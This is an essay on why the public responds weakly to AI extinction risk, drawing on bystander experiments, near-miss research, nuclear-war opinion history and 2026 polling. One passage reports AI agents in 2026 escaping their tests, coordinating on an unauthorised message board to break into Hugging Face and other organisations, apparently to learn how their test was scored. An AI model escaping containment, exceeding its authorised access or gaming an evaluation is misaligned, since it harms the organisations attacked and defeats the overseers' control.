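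Suppose Denise could spend 100 hours studying AI policy and campaigning for a law that would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and her work had a one-in-10-million chance of deciding whether the law passed. Her own risk of dying would fall by one in a billion, about the risk of driving a little over 100 metres on an American road. If she cares only about herself, she should spend the time on almost anything else.

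If she cares about everyone equally, the answer reverses. One billionth of 8 billion is eight, so her 100 hours would save eight lives on average. But that assumes she picks the right law. If she has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a law that helps and a 40 per cent chance of supporting one that does equal harm, the average falls to 1.6 lives. That is still a good use of 100 hours, but the estimate depends on numbers nobody can check, and her mother needs care this week. Ranking AI below health insurance is a reasonable choice for her, even if it would be a poor one for a senator.

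People leave many dangers to specialists. Denise, a dispatcher in Ohio, doesn't inspect the bridges her buses cross, because engineers do that and would lose their jobs if they did it badly. Price warned in 2023 that AI had no comparable institutions. He thought the responsibility therefore fell on anyone able to influence the discussion, by which he meant bodies such as *Nature* rather than people like Denise. Still, most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, so they can't consistently leave the problem to the companies and would have to want someone else to oversee them.

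That may not take 100 hours. The sociologist Michael Schudson compared a good citizen to a parent beside a swimming pool, who will jump in if a child is in trouble but isn't studying the water. Denise could treat AI the same way, reading little about it until something goes wrong and then calling her senator. Her plan would work only if something alarming happened early enough for people to respond and she recognised it.

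## Why do warnings and accidents not always raise the alarm?

People judge how serious a danger is partly by watching how others react, so a group can fail to respond to a real emergency because everyone in it looks calm. People also take a warning less seriously when it comes from someone who profits from the danger, and an accident that does little harm can make the next one seem less worrying.

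The events of 2026 were a fairly good test of whether warnings and accidents raise alarm. AI agents broke into outside companies in July, and in September the head of a leading laboratory called for slower development. Pollsters asked only a few questions in the same wording before and after these events, and the answers show no general jump in alarm. Much of the public had turned against AI before the first accident.

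### Smoke in a small room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, as a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, describes, they released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. The essay *Bystander Apathy* gives the results for the three versions:

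- when a student was alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke;
- when three students sat together and none knew about the experiment, someone reported it in 38 per cent of the groups;
- when a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10 per cent reported it.

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98 per cent of the groups, because the chance that none of them did would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2 per cent.

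The two standard explanations are diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to someone else to act, and pluralistic ignorance, in which each worried student tried to look calm while checking the others, saw two calm faces, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The second explanation fits better with what students who had stayed put said afterwards, which was that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

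Groups don't always behave like this. Richard Philpot and his colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. But a fight is obvious, while the danger from AI is more ambiguous, like smoke from a vent, which could be several things.

When Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, reads that AI agents have broken into a company, she might look up to see whether anyone else in the office has noticed. Nobody mentions it, so she doesn't either. Her colleagues may have read the same story and said nothing because she didn't.

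### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that people still leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. He argues that no event will serve as such a signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person.

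He gives several reasons:

1. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he produced one.
2. Sceptics can explain away each success. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about machines, but they also learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought.
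3. Leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, or when their own work stops feeling difficult. By then it would be too late to prepare.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the experts agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much less confidently than before. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. By the end of 2019, the best systems were scoring around 90 per cent on these schemas.

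Events since then support his claim that every sign will be arguable. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a page of an AI safety FAQ, gives an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a typical candidate for an alarm, if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, but people had not agreed on what that would mean, and most people's lives went on as before.

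But Yudkowsky also predicted that, right up to the end, people would fear looking stupid if they talked about AGI being imminent. That looks less accurate now. By September 2026, company heads were discussing the danger openly and most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2021 that a fire alarm is the wrong way to think about the public conversation on AI. She seems to have been right at least in that people became willing to discuss the danger over several years, without any single event settling the matter.

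The comparison between AI warnings and fire alarms has another weakness. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. People also know to leave the building when a fire alarm sounds, whereas someone who heard even an unmistakable alarm about AI would still wonder what to do next.

### Guessing what others think

In Rethink Priorities' survey of April 2023, Americans guessed that about twice as many people expected AI to cause extinction within ten years as really did. This is the most direct test of whether pluralistic ignorance keeps people quiet about AI, and it is evidence against that explanation, which predicts that people underestimate how worried others are.

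In research on a related subject, *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2025) asked 1,000 Americans, in two nationally representative samples, how many future generations deserve moral concern and how many the government should take into account. People underestimated how many generations their fellow citizens cared about. In *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support*, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with 6,464 people and found that both Republicans and Democrats widely supported institutions to protect future generations, but vastly underestimated how many others did. Correcting the mistake raised people's own support. Americans similarly misjudge each other's views on climate policy.

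These results may not conflict. The psychologist David Landy and his colleagues have shown that people tend to guess percentages too near the middle, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. The true figure in the 2023 survey was only about 9 per cent, so wrong guesses would tend to be too high. Support for protecting future generations is widespread, so most wrong guesses about it would be too low.

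By the same reasoning, Americans would probably underestimate how many of them are concerned about human survival, which was 73 per cent in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll. That alone would not show that anyone was hiding a fear. A better test would be to compare Denise's guess about how worried her colleagues are with what the colleagues themselves say.

Pluralistic ignorance should also weaken when newspapers report that most people share a worry, as they did repeatedly in September. If Law and colleagues' results apply to AI, those reports should have made some readers more willing to support action.

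The students in the smoky room mostly decided that there was no fire, while most Americans say that AI might be dangerous. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to better explain why Americans do so little about it. Each person can believe in the danger and still expect Congress, the companies or other voters to deal with it.

### Warnings from the people building it

An AI company that warns of catastrophe but keeps selling AI is a little like a participant in the smoky room experiment who says "I think that's a fire" and keeps filling in the questionnaire. People who hear the warning have to decide whether to go by what the company says or what it does.

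People tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. In 1966 the psychologist Elaine Walster and her colleagues published experiments in which people read arguments from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that the courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

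It is hard to say which of these positions an AI company is in. Warning that its product could kill everyone may frighten off customers and invite regulation, but it also advertises how powerful the product is, and strict rules might keep smaller rivals out. People can therefore hear the same warning as an admission of danger or as marketing.

Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 26 per cent of Americans in Politico's September poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. The share in France was almost the same. The other respondents didn't necessarily think the warnings were sincere, since some may have had no opinion.

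Many Americans worry about AI even though they distrust the leaders of the companies building it. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders, and 73 per cent were concerned about what AI could mean for human survival. At least 47 per cent (74 + 73 − 100) must therefore hold both views, and the true share is probably higher.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more supportive. These findings are only correlations, and support was high almost everywhere, which leaves little room for differences. But they suggest that a company's poor reputation affects public demand for regulation less than whether people believe in the danger.

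People who give something up to speak out should be more convincing. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it of "gambling with our lives" had no product to sell, but nobody seems to have tested whether the public found him more believable than his former employer.

### When nothing terrible happens

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but didn't, usually because of luck. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have found that people often treat a near miss as a success, when it would be more sensible to check what nearly went wrong.

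In one experiment, students and NASA staff operated an imaginary rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also heard that the rover had got through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. The earlier luck did not change the 40 per cent risk, but it seems to have made that risk feel more acceptable.

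Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, several shuttles had come back with damaged seals, and managers gradually came to accept the damage as part of an ordinary flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

It isn't always a mistake to take comfort from survival. Suppose the rover's operators don't know how dangerous storms are. They think the chance of wrecking the wheels is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 5 per cent, which averages 22.5 per cent. If the rover then survives three storms, the probability that the higher figure is right falls to about 20 per cent:

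0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.95³) = 0.216 ÷ 1.073 ≈ 0.20

Their estimate for the next storm should fall to about 12 per cent. The people in the experiment couldn't reason this way, because they already knew the risk.

Because the risk from AI is unknown, each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. But that inference assumes that future systems will be like past ones. AI developers keep releasing more capable systems, so harmless failures by weaker ones are a less reliable guide to what the next system will do.

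Everyday use may have a similar effect. A Chapman University survey of Americans' fears found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Hundreds of uneventful conversations with a chatbot may reassure people, or people who already worry about AI may avoid chatbots.

Near misses can also raise the alarm. In a 2012 paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin divided near misses into those that people see as disasters that did not happen and those that people see as disasters that almost happened. In their studies of decisions about hurricanes, people who heard that earlier storms had left their neighbours' property undamaged became less interested in insurance. The effect went away if they also heard about a close call, such as a tree that fell on an empty car and would have hurt anyone inside.

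### The cycle of attention

The economist Anthony Downs, in a 1972 article about the environment, argued that public interest in many American social problems rises and falls in five stages:

1. The problem exists and experts are worried, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they are confident that society can fix it.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
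4. They become discouraged, bored or frightened, and a newer problem takes their attention.
5. Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, though any agencies or laws created in the second stage may live on.

Downs thought this was most likely when a problem harms only a minority, when other people benefit from its causes, and when it is not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. The first two conditions fit AI well, but the third does not, since films about AI draw large audiences.

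The warnings of 2023 followed part of this pattern. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, a large change for eight months. The extinction statement came out in that period, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT had been released just before it began, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the warnings. YouGov found slightly less concern about human extinction in November 2023 than in April.

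Trippenbach and colleagues saw little strong evidence by late 2025 that prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. Warnings can affect the people who come to hear them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people at a Harvard event estimated AI existential risk before and after the talks, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. But the second estimates came straight after the talks, and there was no comparison group. Someone who only reads a headline would presumably change their views much less.

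Downs's stages are a useful description, but they don't predict how long each stage will last, and almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit them in hindsight.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

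At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during incorrectly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. That month one of its researchers resigned, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American companies to cooperate in slowing AI down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the proposal, but President Trump called the extinction warnings a hoax.

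The safety FAQ's typical example of a "warning shot", which it distinguishes from a fire alarm, is an AI trying to break out of a lab. Something very close to that happened in July, and people could still argue about it. A worried person would point out that hundreds of agents had cooperated to attack a real company without being asked to. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking, that Anthropic's incidents began with human error, and that the victims recovered.

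Both are describing a near miss. The break-in is good evidence that companies can't reliably contain their agents. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm an escape would do, because these agents weren't trying to hurt anyone and future systems will be more capable. Someone who had heard that a loss of control means extinction might even find the news reassuring.

### What changed in the polls

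Headlines in late September gave different impressions. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), while YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). About a week later, Quinnipiac called the answers to one of its main questions "little changed" since March.

Only questions that pollsters have repeated are much use here:

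| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (published by August 2026) |
| Gallup: workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (published September 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end the human race | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
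| YouGov: conservatives concerned about the same | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Quinnipiac's two polls fit the dates best, since one came before the break-ins and the other after the September warnings. The two-point fall between them could easily be chance, but a ten-point rise would almost certainly have shown up. The larger change came before any of the accidents became public, when the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose 11 points from 44 per cent in Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll. Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that by March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities.

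The Chapman survey also suggests that fear had grown before July. Its data come from the spring, when fears about AI ranked among the ten most common for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of it hurting the economy came seventh.

Quinnipiac's question is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe because it asks about people's day-to-day lives. Someone could read every report on the break-ins without changing their mind about whether AI helps them at work. The question about human survival would be much more useful, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure to compare it with.

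Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. TechSpot's *Pew survey* puts the latest share of people more concerned than excited about AI at 52 per cent, the same as in August 2023. But someone who goes from slightly more concerned than excited to terrified gives the same answer both times, so the unchanged figure could hide a lot of growing fear. The result also came out before the September warnings. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares it with four other surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one, but this doesn't show whether the break-ins changed opinion.

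Gallup found a clear rise of seven points in a year, which Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. But that year began long before agents broke into a technology company in July, and the break-in would be an unlikely reason for people to start worrying about their own jobs.

Hacking secure systems ranked first among the high risks in October's ABC poll, and the July agents had done this. It is unclear whether the break-ins caused the concern, because there is no earlier poll result for the question and people had already worried about hackers for decades.

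YouGov's figures come closest to measuring fear of extinction, and they show a large rise among liberals and none among conservatives. If the break-ins alone had frightened people, some conservatives should have become more concerned too. Perhaps they did for a few weeks, until Trump told them the danger was a hoax, and his claim may have made liberals more concerned. YouGov's earlier figures are from 2023, so much of the change could have happened before 2026.

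The election campaign is hard to separate from all this. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 24 per cent of Americans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the highest share for any policy area. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 22 per cent said so, while only 7 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of Republicans said the same of immigration. So AI regulation was less partisan than most issues, and party supporters had less reason to adopt a fixed view of it. But by the autumn candidates were arguing about data centres, and YouGov found 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious.

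The break-ins could have affected opinion in ways these questions don't measure. In September, 86 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. On the pace of AI, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether the break-ins raised these figures by twenty points or not at all. A poll in August would have helped most, because the public had by then heard about the break-ins but not yet Amodei's essay, the president's reply or the last two months of the campaign.

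## How did the public respond to the threat of nuclear war?

By the early 1980s, most Americans believed they would die in a nuclear war, and most of them did nothing to prevent one. Large campaigns against nuclear weapons arose around 1960 and again in the early 1980s, but the first grew while unusually few people expected a war. Most people carried on as before, even though a nuclear war was far easier to picture than an AI catastrophe is.

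In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes American concern about the bomb as cyclical, with years of activism giving way to years of apparent indifference.

### After Hiroshima

The first cycle began in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Boyer's later book, *By the Bomb's Early Light*, describes how scientists who had worked on the bomb tried to frighten the public into supporting international control of atomic energy. They failed, and Boyer thinks the fear they stirred up made Americans more willing to support a larger arsenal, which seemed to be the remaining way to stay safe.

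Some of that fear was older than the bomb. In 1914, H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs destroying cities. Crease explains in *Nuclear fear revisited* that the historian of science Spencer Weart found the same plots and images in disaster stories from before the nuclear age. In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Weart (2012) uses these images to explain why people have never dreaded climate change as much as nuclear energy, although they understand the harm from fossil fuels better than ever. But AI also has a long history of frightening stories, from Talos to Čapek's robots, so if people fear nuclear weapons more than AI, Hiroshima probably explains the difference better than old stories do.

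At first, many Americans thought they could live through an atomic war. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. In the early 1950s, 68 per cent of people thought the armed forces could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. About 40 per cent rated their own chances of surviving as poor, rising to about 70 per cent by 1983.

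### Fallout in the milk

In the 1950s, people began to fear nuclear tests as well as nuclear war. American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 radioactive strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began campaigning against nuclear tests in November 1957. One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt in testing. Thousands of people attended SANE's rally in New York in May 1960.

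Few of them expected a war soon. Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether another world war was likely within five years, and Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, collects the answers:

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | Korean War |
| August 1959 | 19% | Campaign against nuclear tests |
| September 1961 | 53% | Berlin crisis |
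| April 1963 | 24% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | American escalation in Vietnam |

In *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller analysed about 200 poll questions on these expectations and found that the answers generally rose and fell with Cold War events. According to Boyer, opposition to nuclear testing often moved the other way, weakening when tension with the Soviet Union rose and growing when it eased. People who fear an enemy may want more weapons, while parents who hear that milk contains strontium-90 have good reason to want the tests to stop.

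The US government tried to get a fearful public to prepare for nuclear war. President Kennedy urged Americans in 1961 to build fallout shelters, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a booklet on civil defence. When people chose the most important of eight issues in a national survey in January 1963, "danger of a world war" came second with 24 per cent. Only 2 per cent chose fallout shelters, and 41 per cent called them the least important.

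### A week in October

The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a review of Weart's book, describes nuclear fear as peaking during the crisis, and many people remember something close to panic. One man recalled that his parents moved his bed into their room because it might be their last night alive.

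Smith found much less panic in a survey from the time. Researchers had interviewed people in two Illinois communities that spring and reinterviewed 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November. Sixty-five per cent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, up from 28 per cent in the spring. But only 11.5 per cent had done anything differently because of Cuba, and about 4 per cent had taken any step to protect themselves. Slightly more people called themselves very happy than had in the spring.

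The two governments settled the crisis on 28 October, the day after the interviews began, so most of these people probably answered after the worst was over. That could explain their happiness, and it may have led them to understate how frightened they had been. It is less likely to explain why so few had changed their behaviour. A better explanation may be that people in Illinois could do little about Soviet ships in the Atlantic.

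### Quiet after 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Public interest then collapsed. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 turned up in 1964. The share of Americans who named war, and especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965.

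Nuclear weapons development continued after the treaty. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after it than in the five years before, although a voluntary halt had covered nearly three of the earlier years. Engineers also learned to fit many warheads, each with its own target, on a single missile.

Boyer gives several reasons for the quiet:

- Treaties and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, which was partly true.
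- The tests had moved underground, so people no longer saw mushroom clouds or read about fallout.
- Officials promised a golden age of cheap nuclear power, and these hopes offset fears of the bomb.
- Strategy became a subject for specialists, who assured the public that neither side would attack if both could retaliate.
- The Vietnam War took over the news and the peace movement.

The last of these has the clearest support. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent nuclear war. SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name that year. Student activists organising in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared less about the arms race than about rubbish collection, much as Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, cares less about AI than about the county's roads.

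The polls also show that people's ranking of a problem can depend little on how likely they think it is. Between April 1963 and June 1965, the share of Americans expecting a world war within five years rose from 24 to 34 per cent, while nuclear war was disappearing from their lists of urgent problems.

### From Hiroshima's survivors to everyone else

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton based his explanation on interviews with 75 survivors in Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that soon after the explosion, with people dying around them, they had stopped feeling anything. They knew what was happening, but they could not have kept going if they had responded to all of it. Lifton called this psychic numbing.

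Lifton then applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. He believed that people cope with the thought of their own death by expecting something to outlast them, such as their children, their work or the natural world. A nuclear war could destroy all of these. He argued that people avoid facing that by deadening their feelings about what they know and carrying on as usual.

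Lifton's interviews are good evidence about the survivors, who had a shock to recover from, but weak evidence about people who had only read about the bombing. Lifton and other clinicians also described patients, artists and scientists who had vivid nightmares of nuclear war, but Fiske points out that these people were not typical of the public. To test the wider claim, researchers would have needed to interview a representative sample at length, and as of 1986 she knew of nobody who had.

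There are hints that people buried their fear of nuclear war. When a power failure darkened the north-eastern United States one evening in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had started. But an attack was an obvious explanation for a sudden blackout at the time, even for people with no buried fear.

Boyer's main objection is that numbing can't explain the cycles. If the thought of annihilation is always unbearable, people should have avoided it in 1960 as well as in 1970. The Illinois survey raises a similar problem, since people thought about the bomb more when the danger was greatest. The shares who had thought about death, money and health all fell during the crisis, probably because Cuba had pushed other subjects out of people's minds. The fall for death, from 37 to 29 per cent, is therefore probably not a sign of the numbing Lifton described.

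### Asking with and without a list

A simpler explanation for the quiet is that people worried about nuclear war when someone mentioned it and otherwise rarely thought about it. In a 1986 paper, "The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions", the survey researchers Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick compared two ways of asking what the most important problem facing the country was. People who answered in their own words seldom mentioned nuclear war, but many more chose it when it appeared on a list.

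The usual question asks about problems facing "this country today", which might lead people to leave out a future danger to the whole world, but changing the wording made little difference. The researchers concluded that people were sincerely concerned about nuclear war but that it did not readily come to mind.

*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, which Krosnick later wrote with Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), reported a different result for global warming. A new version of the question drew out more concern about it than the traditional one did. Low rankings in open questions can therefore have more than one cause, so we can't assume that the finding about nuclear war applies to AI. The British survey suggests that it might, since fewer people wrote down AI as a cause of extinction than picked it from a list.

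Listing dangers in a poll question reminds people of a danger they had forgotten, but it can also make them think that the pollster considers it important, so neither asking with a list nor asking without one is simply correct.

### Expecting to die

Fiske's review is the most complete account of what ordinary people thought about nuclear war in the early 1980s. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people surveyed in Chicago put it at one in two. Since most people didn't expect to survive such a war, Fiske estimated that they put their own chance of dying in one at about one in three.

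Most people told researchers that nuclear war frightened them but that they rarely thought about it. Few wrote to politicians, joined or gave money to a campaign, or signed a petition. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske contrasted the horror people expected with how little they felt or did about it. She compared them to a friend with cancer and similar odds, who seldom worried about it and went on with her normal life.

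The public's estimates of the risk of nuclear war may have been no firmer than Denise's one-in-ten estimate for AI. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about half of Americans said nuclear war was fairly or very unlikely in the next ten years.

When researchers asked people to describe a nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as many abstract descriptions as concrete ones. One person said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Respondents also talked more about ruined buildings than about people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. Most people's mental picture was therefore vague, even though they had a real example to draw on. Anti-nuclear campaigners had more detailed pictures, possibly because they thought about the subject for several minutes a day.

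Campaigners held only somewhat stronger opinions than everyone else. They differed more in how often they thought about the danger and in their sense of political efficacy, the belief that one's actions can influence what governments do. They thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody could survive one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought that people could survive a war but that citizens could not prevent it. Each group's actions made sense given its beliefs, and people who thought nothing would help took no action.

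This last group may have been right that one person could do almost nothing, and Fiske was careful not to call them irrational. She also warned her colleagues, who spent their working lives on nuclear war, not to assume that everyone else secretly shared their alarm. People who work on AI risk could easily make the same mistake.

Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish whether feeling effective makes people more likely to join campaigns or results from joining them.

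### The freeze

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the nuclear freeze campaign. In June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that year voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them.

Most Americans already supported the campaign's policy. About 77 per cent favoured a mutual freeze, and Fiske reports that support for the idea had held firm since 1945. But the political situation had changed. Relations with Moscow had worsened, and President Reagan was expanding the arsenal while some of his officials talked about surviving a nuclear war. In another article, Smith shows that support for major efforts to reach nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union rose from 58 per cent in 1975 to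 71 per cent in 1984.

Forsberg's proposal also gave people something simple to do. Voters could support it without understanding missiles, and churches, town meetings and existing peace groups could spread it. Without such organisations, people who supported a freeze had little opportunity to act on their opinion. Campaigners tended to have been politically active before, and many had friends and family who approved.

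Further frightening information had less effect than the campaign's supporters might have hoped. In late 1983, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter", and ABC broadcast the television film *The Day After*. Powell finds in a master's thesis on that year's polls that the public thought nuclear war no more imminent afterwards than before.

The superpowers never agreed to a freeze, and Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. Three years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign contributed to the treaty.

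### Fear after the Cold War

Attention faded again as the Cold War ended, and this time the danger had fallen too. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. James Lewis of CSIS argues that dismantling warheads has reduced the risk, because it would take many hundreds of bombs to threaten human existence.

Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke surveyed 1,301 Americans for *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (1994) and found that a majority thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war more likely. Yet by 2016, nuclear weapons ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns, according to FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016).

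Russia's invasion of Ukraine revived public fear of nuclear war. In March 2022, about three-quarters of Americans told AP-NORC that they were at least somewhat concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 45 per cent of Americans thought another world war likely within five to ten years, not far below the 53 per cent who had expected one within five years during the Berlin crisis. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of research since the Cold War, suggests that the threat may now be comparable to that of the Cold War's worst periods. Yet no campaign comparable to the freeze movement has followed.

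### What the comparison suggests for AI

Warnings about nuclear war had most of what warnings about AI lack. People knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima, they didn't have to trust a disputed theory to believe it would happen again, and they knew who the enemy was. Yet most Americans weren't campaigning against nuclear weapons in 1983, which suggests that people don't ignore the risk from AI mainly because they can't picture the catastrophe. A clearer picture might help, but it probably wouldn't be enough.

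An identifiable enemy helped campaigners in some ways, but it also gave people a reason to want more bombs. The threat from AI involves no single enemy, although someone who fears losing a race with China could oppose a slowdown for the same reason.

AI's benefits are a greater obstacle than nuclear power's were. In the 1960s, cheap atomic energy was mostly a promise and few people dealt with a reactor at work, whereas Denise uses a chatbot every day. A nuclear freeze also required agreement between only two governments, which could watch each other's missile sites by satellite. A pause in AI development would have to cover many companies in several countries, and in the 2026 polls only about half the public in the six countries surveyed supported one.

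Belief that a war was coming doesn't explain when people mobilised. In 1951, 76 per cent expected one, yet there was no campaign against the bomb comparable to SANE or the freeze campaign. The timing fits better with whether people thought action could work and whether an organisation gave them something to do. These are hard to separate, because SANE and the freeze campaign gave people a way to act and may have convinced them by doing so that acting was worthwhile.

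Data centres may be AI's closest equivalent to strontium-90 in the milk. They affect people living nearby who never think about extinction, and those people can vote against them. The fallout campaign shows why relying on such an issue is risky. Once the tests moved underground, the milk became safer and most of the campaigners turned to other causes, while both countries went on building bombs. If Denise's county bans data centres, she may get lower electricity bills and a quieter road, but companies could train the same AI systems somewhere else.

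## How does the public response to climate change compare?

People respond to climate change much as they respond to AI. Most accept that it is dangerous, but few make it a top priority. Several possible explanations for the weak response to AI don't apply to climate change, because it has already begun, scientists agree on its main cause, and effects such as flooded streets are easy to picture. If people neglected AI risk mainly because it has no precedent or because experts disagree about it, we would expect them to do far more about climate change.

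Researchers have had longer to test explanations for the public response to climate change than for the response to AI risk. Two popular explanations, that the danger feels too distant and that people have a limited supply of worry, have done badly in tests.

### A warm winter in Norway

In the winter of 2000–01, snow came about two months late to a community of 14,000 people in western Norway. The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent a year there and interviewed 46 people. In *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), she gives the place the pseudonym Bygdaby. November was 5°C warmer than the 30-year average. The ski area opened on 26 December with one run of artificial snow, after its owner had spent about 1.8 million dollars on snowmaking equipment. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked on it fell through and drowned.

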